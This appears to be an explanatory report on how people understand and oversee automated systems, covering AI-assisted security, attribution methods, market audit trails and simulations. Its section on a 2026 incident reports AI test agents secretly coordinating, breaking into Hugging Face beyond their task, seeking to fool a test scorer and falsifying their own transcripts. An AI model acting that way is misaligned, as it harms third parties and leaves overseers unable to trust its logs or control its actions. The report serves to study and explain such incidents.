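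Researchers distinguish errors of commission, where someone follows an aid's wrong advice, from errors of omission, where someone misses a problem the aid did not flag (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). In a cybersecurity experiment reported in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), some participants made errors of commission, abandoning correct answers because the AI was confidently wrong. Others ignored correct advice that sounded unsure. People were evidently responding to the assistant's tone, which is a poor guide to its accuracy.

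Practitioners seem well aware of the danger of over-reliance. Participants in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked it above hallucination (a model's invention of facts). One said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks". Many still wanted to adopt the tools, partly because of competitive pressure. Requiring analysts to reach their own verdict before they see the AI's reduces over-reliance, but it also loses much of the time the assistant was meant to save.

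### Defences that act before anyone looks

Some defences act without waiting for an analyst. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which seven computer systems attacked one another's software and repaired their own without human help. Repairing a program took it out of service for a while, so a repair wasn't always worth making. In a DARPA contest that ended in 2025, AI systems competed to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software.

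A defensive action can also do more damage than most attacks. The security company CrowdStrike runs software on its customers' computers and regularly updates it with descriptions of new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, the company sent a faulty update to Windows machines. The update called for 21 pieces of input but the software supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed the whole computer.

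CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, by Microsoft's estimate, it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, or more than 100,000 a minute. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Many machines kept crashing on restart before they could receive a fix, so people had to repair them by hand.

This failure was fairly easy to explain, because there was no attacker and CrowdStrike traced the crashes to one update and published a detailed account within weeks. But an automatic check had wrongly approved the update, and customers' machines installed it before anybody could judge it. Customers had good reason to allow this, since attackers can exploit any delay. Releasing the update to a small share of machines first would have limited the damage. Instead, one supplier's mistake reached 8.5 million machines at once, though these were less than 1 per cent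 of all Windows computers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and for a week neither company knew whose agents they were. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task and had to retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it had succeeded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

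The table draws on METR's report, OpenAI's own technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to agents that are passing messages during a test, and let the test continue | |
| 5–6 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal store of software packages, and rebuild it | |
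| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents start a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Staff don't know about the attack | Agents break in over a weekend before the company shuts them out |
| 16 July | | The company announces the attack but can't identify the attacker |
| 17 July | The company asks, as a customer, whether its data are affected | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The company confirms that it has already replaced two of them |

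Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion through AI triage, which connected several weak signals. It then used AI agents to analyse the attacker's actions and, by its own account, did in hours what would usually take days. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later count of about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days. An average of one action every 22 seconds is very slow by the standards of financial markets, but an analyst who spent five minutes on each would need about 183 eight-hour shifts to review them all.

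Hugging Face first tried to investigate using commercial AI models, but their safety filters, another automated defence, blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to a model it could run on its own machines.

By 16 July, Hugging Face could describe what the attacker had done but not who it was. OpenAI had the agents' logs but hadn't connected them with the attack. Each company had only part of the evidence, much as a trading firm sees only its own orders. They made the link only after comparing credentials and finding the same outside account in both investigations.

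According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had also missed earlier warning signs. In June, its staff correctly explained where the suspicious activity came from but did not foresee what it could lead to. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company built this monitoring after it knew what to look for.

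SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the techniques used in the incident were mundane and only the autonomy was new. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' coordination and their discovery of previously unknown flaws. Either way, an experienced analyst could probably have understood any single step, but it was much harder to see how thousands of steps by hundreds of agents fitted together.

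### What the agents were trying to do

METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent two staff members to OpenAI for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their main sources were the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of each agent's actions and chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). Even if the transcripts had averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person would have needed more than 30 working years to read them all.

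The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to other AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could by hand. They also traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts, and from this estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the investigated agents' activity on the message board.

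The AI readers made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third described an agent's plainly deceptive action without making the deception clear. The readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had lied.

Hugging Face judged from the outside that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test. The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared related to such tests. OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

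According to METR, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the hidden data without solving their tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the data. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool this check, and they attacked Hugging Face partly to look for clues about it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the data straight away. Like many Facebook users, they were acting on a folk theory about a program they couldn't see.

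Some of OpenAI's own figures support METR's account. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198. An agent that has concluded its task is impossible has little reason to look for a solution. Which account is right matters for prevention, because better protection for the solutions would have removed the motive OpenAI describes, but agents trying to understand the scorer might have attacked anyway.

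METR could also see how the attack spread. Of the 533 agents it counted as active on the message board before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their task but expected it to help the group. No single agent was responsible for the whole attack. The agent that started the message board asked for Hugging Face credentials, another found some, and others later coordinated the break-in. Campedelli warned that investigators might be unable to establish which agent began a harmful act. In this case investigators largely could, because the agents had communicated in writing and most of the messages survived.

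The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because the agents had looked for ways to falsify them, again to fool the scorer. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, in which an agent ran one command but made it look as if it had run another. All of these were small and obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would be harder to find. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is consistent with METR's finding only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

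METR also doesn't know why many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, so it can't say what they would have done next.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says that any removal important to the conclusions was noted. The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

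## Do explanations of individual models help people understand the whole?

METR's investigators had to work out what hundreds of agents did together. Regulators and firms usually want to know only how one model reached its output. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites an industry survey in which financial firms raised this issue most often when they discussed AI with supervisors. A firm can choose a model that is simple enough to read, use a separate method to explain the outputs of one that isn't, or study the model's internal workings.

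### Readable models, post-hoc methods and model internals

A trading program might sell 1,000 shares if the price has fallen by more than 1 per cent and the bid-ask spread is wider than 5 cents. This program is a small decision tree, a model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, and anyone can read it. A generalised additive model is also readable because it adds up a separate contribution from each input, and a person can plot each one as a curve.

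Models quickly become hard to follow as they grow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a theory that people can follow only about seven rules. Simpler models may also perform worse. Aldridge and colleagues report that making a model more interpretable typically reduces its performance by 15 to 30 per cent, but they took this figure from an earlier review, and the loss must vary a lot from task to task.

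Now suppose a neural network has learned the same selling rule in a form nobody can read. The price has fallen by 1.2 per cent, the spread is 8 cents, and the program sells. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) creates many slightly altered versions of this situation, runs the program on each, and fits a simple model to the results. If the altered spreads range from 6 to 10 cents, only the size of the price fall affects the decision, so LIME attributes the sale to the fall. If they range from 3 to 13 cents, the spread affects it too. Each explanation is accurate for its range, but a user who sees the first without knowing the range could easily conclude that the program ignores the spread.

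A counterfactual explanation instead gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Here, the program would not have sold if the price had fallen by only 1 per cent.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that post-hoc explanations can misrepresent how a model reached its decision, change drastically when the input changes slightly, and seem plausible when they are misleading. There is also no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. Even a perfect explanation would cover only one program. If the spread was 8 cents because other firms' programs had just cancelled their bids, the explanation would include the spread but not the cancellations.

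Researchers can also look inside the network. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth et al., 2026) summarises the main methods. A single artificial neuron is hard to interpret because it usually responds to many unrelated inputs. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, converts the neurons' activity into a much larger set of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. Researchers have extracted millions of these features from large language models. Other researchers look for circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation. Researchers can also replace part of the network's internal activity and see whether the output changes. This tests what causes the output more directly than LIME does.

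A trading network might be easier for its owner to predict if it had a feature that tracked a familiar idea, such as "buyers are disappearing". This is in line with the three conditions that Popowski and colleagues proposed. But the owner can't look for such features in competitors' networks.

### What Shapley values leave out

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. SHAP treats a model's inputs as the players. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that it was among the explanation methods UK financial firms used most in 2024. Researchers can also treat whole programs as the players, which makes Shapley values a natural candidate for explaining a system of programs.

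Let v(S) be the loss when only the programs in group S are running, and let n be the total number of programs. The Shapley value of program i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of programs in S and the sum covers every group that doesn't include i. In words, switch on the programs one at a time, note how much the loss grows when program i joins, and average this over every possible order. If there is no loss when nothing is running, the values add up to the total loss.

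The table compares two systems, each with two trading programs, A and B.

| | Joint fault | Separate faults |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with A alone | 0 | 50 |
| Loss with B alone | 0 | 50 |
| Loss with both | 100 | 100 |
| Shapley value of A | 50 | 50 |
| Shapley value of B | 50 | 50 |
| Loss prevented by switching off A | 100 | 50 |
| Interaction between A and B | 100 | 0 |

With a joint fault, program A adds nothing if it starts first and 100 if it starts second, which averages 50. With separate faults, it adds 50 either way. The Shapley values are the same in both cases because, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, the method divides every joint effect equally among the programs involved. But the two systems need different remedies. An inspector who ran each program alone would find the separate faults but miss the joint one.

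The bottom row of the table measures what the Shapley values miss. For two programs, the interaction is

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither).

Interaction indices extend this idea to larger groups. Researchers defined the first in 1999, but *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) criticizes it because its scores don't add up to the total. For the joint fault, the 1999 index gives each program 50 and the pair 100, a total of 200 for a loss of 100. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each program 0 and the pair 100.

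The choice of index matters more with three programs. Suppose all three together cause a loss of 100, and no smaller group causes any. An analyst who scores only single programs and pairs has to divide the three-way effect among them. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair 33.3 and each program 0. *Faith-Shap* (2022) proposes an index that fits the losses of all the groups as closely as possible, which gives each pair 50 and each program −16.7. Both sets of scores add up to 100, and both assign part of the loss to pairs that cause none. The usual mathematical requirements don't determine which index is right, as *Faith-Shap* acknowledges.

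The analyst could include larger groups, but a hundred programs form 161,700 groups of three and about 3.9 million groups of four. Directly measuring the interaction within a group of k programs takes 2ᵏ runs, one for each combination of programs switched on and off, so a group of four needs 16 runs for each setting of the other 96 programs. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) replaces these 2ᵏ runs with a single calculation, but only for models with a particular mathematical structure.

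People often study only individual effects and a few selected pairs. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends this partly because interactions usually weaken quickly as groups get larger. That is reasonable for many models, but in the three-program example, a tester who ran each pair with the third program switched off would find no pair worth selecting. *shapiq* (2024) presents software for calculating interactions of any size, but warns that displaying them could overload readers with information.

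### Attribution in simulated crises

In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied crises in a simulated economy, financial market and social network, all populated by language-model agents. They used Shapley values to work out how much each action by each agent contributed to a crisis. To calculate these values, they reran the simulation many times, replacing different sets of actions with ones that experts considered safe.

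Four agents acting five times each produce 20 actions and more than a million possible sets of actions. Tang and colleagues therefore used random samples, and 1,000 samples typically came very close to the exact values. When GPT-4o mini played the agents, most of the risk in the simulated economy built up in about the first 30 per cent of the time before the crisis. In the simulated market, a few agents with short-term strategies drove the risk, which built up just before the crisis.

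Investigators of the 2010 crash wanted this sort of answer, but they could not rerun 6 May without the large sale. The method also depends on which action counts as safe. The seller may get more of the blame if the safe alternative to a fast sale is not selling at all than if it is selling slowly. Because these are Shapley values, they still divide joint effects equally.

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) applied a related method to two weeks of activity by 1.67 million users of the social network Bluesky. For one topic, the tenth of users with the most followers accounted for 24 per cent of the result. When the researchers repeated the calculation with panels of 100 people chosen from the most visible 5 per cent of users, that group's share rose to 48 per cent. An increase is to be expected when panels include only prominent users, but random panels of 100 were also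 inaccurate, giving the top 1 per cent of users a share of 0.8 per cent instead of 3.7 per cent.

These shares divide up the value of a formula that the researchers built from followers, posts and replies. The paper states that they do not estimate what would happen if those users left. If the formula measures how unequal users are instead of how much attention the topic gets, the share of the top 1 per cent rises from 3.7 to 9.7 per cent, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

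### Do explanations improve decisions?

Even an accurate explanation may not help the person who reads it. The best evidence that explanations can help comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), in which factory workers checked electronic products for defects and radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. Some participants also received heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. According to the abstract, the heatmaps improved task performance by 7.7 percentage points compared with using the AI without them. A heatmap is unusually easy to check, because a worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether there is a defect.

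*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and gives a good reason why results vary. An explanation can improve a decision only if it gives the person useful information they don't already have. All three kinds of explanation reliably helped people detect deceptive writing, but they hardly helped people judge the sentiment of a text, because the explanations added little to what people could work out for themselves.

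In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also received a neutral explanation and lower among those who received a persuasive one. This result was exploratory and needs to be replicated.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked separately at cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. When it was wrong, participants answered correctly 33.7 per cent of the time both before and after they saw the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8 to 62.0 per cent. The experiment provided no evidence that explanations helped people catch the AI's mistakes, which is a large part of what regulators want explanations to do.

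Explanations can make people trust a model more. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), participants looked for brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their average trust score was 8.8 for the AI with explanations, 7.3 for the AI without them, and 8.4 for their own manual work. At least one participant's trust was misplaced, since that person praised the explanations but performed poorly.

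*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with 72 people in which the AI's confidence scores affected trust but did not make decisions more accurate. Adding explanations made no significant difference. Earlier research cited in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that telling people an AI was very accurate could help about as much as showing them which features it had used. Explanations may therefore help partly by persuading people to follow a good model, and that persuasion would do harm when the model is wrong.

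All these experiments tested decisions about individual cases, not predictions of how several programs would behave together.

### Security analysts and financial supervisors

Security analysts have little time to read explanations during an investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists the most persistent obstacles to using them: explanations don't fit well into analysts' existing tools, they often refer to a model's features instead of security concepts, and producing them can slow down a live investigation.

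*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four kinds of explanation in a study of 12 security analysts and 12 students. Each participant judged four simulated alerts with each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
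| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence score with optional written reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices tended to trust them too much. Counterfactuals took the most effort, and participants used them to test whether the AI's logic matched their own. The study suggests that the form of an explanation matters, but it can't show that explanations are better than none, because every participant received an explanation for every alert. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and doesn't report how often the AI was right.

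In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that suggests which information to look at for each alert. It then uses SHAP to present evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer. Thirteen people who were not security analysts became 21.1 per cent more accurate and 24 per cent faster with its help. The assistant both selected information and explained it, so the result doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. The researchers trained it on the choices of simulated analysts because records of real analysts' choices are scarce.

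The evidence on financial supervisors is weaker still, because it concerns only what they want. In interviews for *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), supervisors were interested in every type of information about a bank's AI system, while bankers generally thought only some of it was relevant. The interviews do not show whether supervisors who received all of it would spot more faulty models. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, argues in a policy letter on credit scoring that consumers need explanations they can act on, while supervisors need aggregate information to oversee the system. Accurate explanations of individual loan decisions, however many there are, would not show a supervisor that every bank is cutting credit to the same region.

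### Groups of agents that communicate in language

Najarro and colleagues think groups of language-model agents could be easier to understand than their complexity suggests, because the agents communicate in words. They list six channels through which an observer can interpret such agents.

| Channel | What the observer studies |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | How an agent's outputs vary with its inputs |
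| Attributional | Which inputs or internal components were responsible for an output |
| Concept-based | Internal features that track single concepts |
| Mechanistic | Circuits that carry out particular computations |
| Agentic | The agent's written reasoning and its answers to questions |
| Stigmergic | Traces that agents leave in a shared environment, such as files and tool calls |

Only the stigmergic channel, the traces agents leave in a shared environment, is specific to groups. METR relied heavily on this channel when it traced the attack on Hugging Face through the agents' shared messages and files. Najarro and colleagues also describe TerraLingua, a simulated society in which an AI "anthropologist" reconstructs the group's history from its logs and the objects it leaves behind. In another experiment, *Agents of Chaos*, researchers gave six agents email, chat and lasting memory, and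 saw unsafe instructions spread between them.

These examples show that readable traces can reveal how something spread through a group. But *Conversable Complexity* argues for a research programme and doesn't test whether people who use the six channels make better predictions. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so Najarro and colleagues recommend checking that reasoning against evidence from other channels.

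Finding the cause of a failure can be hard even when everything is in writing. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* notes that methods for identifying the agent responsible for a group's failure have stayed below 55 per cent accuracy on one benchmark, in studies of groups of at most five agents. METR did better with hundreds of agents, but it had a known attack to investigate and a large computing budget.

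Most trading programs affect one another through orders and prices, so there may be no conversation to read. Language could still help if the agents record their reasons. Suppose the agents of fifty funds each write that they will sell if volatility doubles. A supervisor who read all fifty plans in advance would know that a large joint sale was possible. This would require the funds to share the plans and the agents to follow them.

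An outcome can be explained even if nobody decided on it. Eisen fully explained from two sellers' rules why a book about flies was priced at $23 million, a price nobody had chosen. Aldridge and colleagues write that it may be impossible in principle to explain an outcome that emerges from several learning agents. Their reason is that no single agent decided on it, which goes too far. Learning agents are much harder to explain because their rules keep changing.

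Their practical proposals don't depend on that claim. They suggest designing agents in readable parts, for example by separating reasoning about facts from reasoning about market sentiment. They also suggest leaving the low-level calculations opaque but requiring an explanation of the broader strategy. Finally, they want new methods that describe collective behaviour directly, and tools that detect when agents depart from their expected patterns.

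Where full transparency is not achievable, Aldridge and colleagues suggest that regulators monitor outcomes, require audit trails and set firm limits on what agents may do. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for individual models. Supervisors could accept a model that is hard to explain if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. If the bank uses the model to calculate how much capital it must hold, supervisors could also set a minimum for the calculated amount.

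To monitor outcomes, someone has to decide in advance which ones are bad. A sudden loss of liquidity is fairly easy to define and detect, but learned collusion is much harder because a market can look calm when programs have settled on high prices.

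## Can better records and simulations show what the whole system is doing?

To monitor a whole market or platform, a supervisor needs records from everyone in it. Even complete records show only what happened, so central banks and researchers also build simulations, in which they can change one thing and rerun events.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The most ambitious record is the US Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which the SEC ordered the exchanges to build after the Flash Crash inquiry. It follows each order for a US share or option through every broker and exchange that handles it.

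Suppose an investor asks a broker to sell 2,000 shares. The broker sends 1,200 to one exchange and 800 to a second broker, which sends them to another exchange. Both brokers and both exchanges report to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) whenever they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. The first broker attaches an identifier to the order for 800 shares, and the second reports the same identifier when the order arrives. The CAT matches the reports at each handover and joins them into a single history. Each customer also has a code, so regulators can connect one person's orders at different brokers.

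The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) gives investigators far more data than they had for the 2010 flash crash. For example, it includes cancelled orders, which were missing from the trade records that Kirilenko and colleagues used. But it doesn't cover futures, so it would have missed the E-mini trading at the centre of that crash.

The 2016 plan for the CAT expected about 58 billion records a day, and the number has since grown to hundreds of billions. Exchanges must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official US time, but brokers are allowed 50 milliseconds for electronic orders. Two brokers' clocks can therefore differ by 100 milliseconds, long enough for 10,000 of London's latency races in succession. An investigator could use the exchanges' reports to work out the sequence of trades in a 25-millisecond crash, but might not be able to tell which of two brokers acted first.

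SEC staff used the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to study the surge in GameStop shares in January 2021, which many people blamed on a short squeeze. The staff's report, published that October, found that the number of accounts trading GameStop in a day rose from about 10,000 to nearly 900,000 within the month. Firms that had bet heavily against GameStop accounted for only a small part of the buying, so a squeeze alone could not explain why the price stayed high. In December 2022, the SEC said the CAT had also helped it build a case against a trader at an asset manager, whom the agency accused of tipping off a friend about the firm's large orders.

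### Who pays for the record, and who appears in it

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has cost much more than planned. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) reports a 2016 estimate of $55.8 million a year and a 2025 budget of more than $248 million. In 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's model for funding it, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025).

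That left the company that runs the CAT without an approved way to charge anyone. Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) therefore showed $156.4 million in expenses and no revenue. The company would have used up its $119.1 million reserve by the end of September and finished the year $37.3 million short. The revised *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) added $15.1 million in fees, which would cover about 40 per cent of the shortfall. Brokers would pay two-thirds of the fees, and the exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies would pay the rest.

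In March 2026 the SEC approved changes to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT): a spending cap, looser processing deadlines and the deletion of data older than three years. It expected the changes to save at least $50 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. Most investigations probably don't need older data, but some do. Prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao nearly five years after the Flash Crash. Even if the CAT had covered futures, its record of his orders could have been deleted by then under a three-year limit.

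Critics object to the CAT's cost, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, also argues that the system exceeds the SEC's legal powers and threatens Americans' rights. AllMind's *SEC Seeks Public Comment on the Consolidated Audit Trail* reports SEC chairman Paul Atkins's statement that recent reforms permanently ended the reporting of personally identifiable information. This change should do little harm to research on crashes. Kirilenko and colleagues, for example, classified accounts by how they traded and didn't need to know who owned them. But the change slows insider-trading cases, because investigators have to ask the broker for a suspect's name.

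The CAT's future is uncertain. In April 2026, the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* asked for comments on a comprehensive review. The questions included whether to eliminate the CAT and rely on other audit trails, according to the law firm Katten's summary, *The CAT's Ninth Life*. SIFMA, the trade association for US securities firms, wants to keep the CAT but have the SEC run it. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* argues that the SEC should pay for the CAT from its own budget, which would also move the cost away from SIFMA's members.

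### Platform data under the Digital Services Act

Social media have no equivalent of the CAT. In the European Union, researchers can instead ask a platform for particular data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. The article applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The data must help researchers study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to children's mental health.

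Researchers apply to the platform for public data, which include posts, likes and shares. According to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*, non-public data include what individual users saw and the results of a platform's tests of its algorithms. Gauthier and colleagues had to pay thousands of people to take part in their study of X's feed, although X already has a record of what it showed everyone.

Researchers need approval from a national regulator to obtain non-public data. This is usually the Irish regulator, because most large platforms have their European base in Ireland. According to the European Commission (2025), researchers must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They don't have to be based in the EU.

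*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an application for TikTok data on paid political content, prompted by Romania's 2024 presidential election. The researchers applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Their request included content that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. In February 2026, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven counts. The researchers had not sufficiently justified the data and time periods they wanted, and they had not proved that they were eligible, because their documents were in the wrong language for the Irish authority.

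Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They had treated the request like a grant application, but it was a legal procedure that required help from their universities' lawyers and security staff. They also accept that such sensitive data justify a heavy burden of proof. However, both had full-time university posts, and two members of their three-person team had taken part in the scheme's pilot, so less experienced applicants will probably find it at least as hard.

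Regulators had received 49 applications for access to non-public platform data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By mid-September, nearly eleven months after the portal opened, they had approved none. Bruns (2026) reports this in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, citing a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. The slow start may be partly due to a new procedure and a single overstretched regulator, but so far the process has given researchers no information about how feeds work.

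Access to public data depends on the platform. Bruns reports that X rejected about three-quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three-quarters. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for making its public data too hard for researchers to get. X later promised free access and agreed not to forbid eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public posts. The Commission accepted these remedies in July 2026. In *X's Data Access Remedies*, Samuel (2026) welcomes them but notes that none of the applicants to X in one independent tracker had received direct access. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*, X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an external audit.

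Even a successful applicant would see only part of the system. Researchers have to name the data they want without knowing exactly what a platform holds. Platforms must publish data catalogues to help, but Weller called the existing ones superficial. A study of how a rumour moves from TikTok to X would need a separate application for each platform. Because the platforms supply the data themselves, researchers also have to check it against other sources, such as court documents and advertising archives.

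### What would have happened otherwise

Even a perfect record would not show what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Suppose the CAT shows that one firm sold a large number of shares, the price fell by a dollar, and ten other firms then sold too. An analyst could delete the first firm's orders and run the rest through the exchange's matching rules again. But the replay would still include the ten firms' sales, although some of those firms may have sold only because the price had fallen. It would also lack any orders that other traders would have sent in a calmer market.

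Experiments can provide the comparison that records lack. Platforms constantly test versions of their feeds on randomly chosen groups of users, and the results would be among the most useful data researchers could request under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. But a test on a small group doesn't show what happens when everyone's feed changes, and regulators won't deliberately cause a market crash to study how it develops. Researchers use agent-based simulation to study these questions.

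To simulate a market crash, a researcher might proceed as follows:

1. Choose the participants and give each a rule. For example, 100 investors buy when the price is below their own estimate of the share's value, ten market makers cancel their bids after a fall of 1 per cent, and one large seller sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume.
2. Program an order book that matches orders as an exchange would.
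3. Give the participants cash, shares and estimates of value, partly at random.
4. Let each participant look at the order book and act. The program matches the orders, and the new prices become the participants' next inputs.
5. Repeat the whole afternoon a thousand times with different random numbers, and count the crashes.
6. Adjust whatever is unknown, such as how quickly market makers cancel, until the simulated prices resemble real ones.
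7. Change one rule and run the same thousand afternoons again.

If 80 of the afternoons end in a crash, and only 30 do when the large seller also takes account of the price, the simulation suggests that the selling method matters a great deal. No record could provide this comparison, because the two sets of afternoons differ only in how the large seller sells. But the result depends on the rules in the first step, and the researcher may have had to guess most of them.

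### When two models fit the same past

Very different rules can reproduce the same history. Suppose a share falls by $2.00 in one minute, $1.60 in the next, then $1.28, and so on, with each fall 80 per cent as large as the last. It loses $10 in total.

Two models match the recorded prices exactly but explain the $10 fall differently. In the first, a large seller lowers the price by $2, and each $1 fall frightens other traders into selling enough to lower it by another $0.80, so the total is 2 / (1 − 0.8) = $10. In the second, everyone is reacting to the same bad news, but some firms take longer than others. The large seller acts first and accounts for $2 of the fall, and the slower firms account for the other $8.

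Suppose a regulator wants to know what would happen if the large seller sold half as much. In the chain-reaction model, the first fall is $1 and the total fall is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = $5. In the news model, the other firms sell anyway, so the share still loses $9. More price data from the same afternoon won't show which forecast is right. The regulator would need different evidence, such as prices from a day when a similar seller appeared without any bad news.

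Real models have many more unknown settings than these two, so a close fit to the past is easier to achieve and less informative. This is the main reason to be cautious about Aldrich and colleagues' simulation of the Flash Crash.

### Simulated fund managers and digital twins

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched Project Logos with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to study how AI fund managers would behave together. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), some of the managers in the simulated market will follow fixed rules and others will be agents built on language models. Researchers will compare how the two kinds allocate money, respond to constraints and interpret information, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less similar.

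For example, researchers could first give ten agents the same language model and the same instructions, then keep the model but give each agent different instructions. If the agents' trades became much less alike, the shared instructions would have caused much of the herding, and a regulator might worry less about funds that use the same model. The BIS also plans to study how the agents amplify one another's actions under stress and what might change their behaviour. It has promised a working prototype and a report, but had published no findings when it announced the project.

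An earlier paper, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), placed language models in a type of experimental market where people tend to produce bubbles even though they know what the asset is worth. The models mostly kept the price close to that value, and their strategies varied less than people's do. A researcher who used them as stand-ins for human traders would therefore underestimate the risk of a bubble.

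This is less of a problem for Logos, because its language-model agents represent other language-model agents. But a real fund would give its agents its own instructions, data and tools, and the central banks may not know what these are. The project can probably show which kinds of agent tend to herd, but it would also need to know which kinds real funds use in order to predict how strongly those funds will herd.

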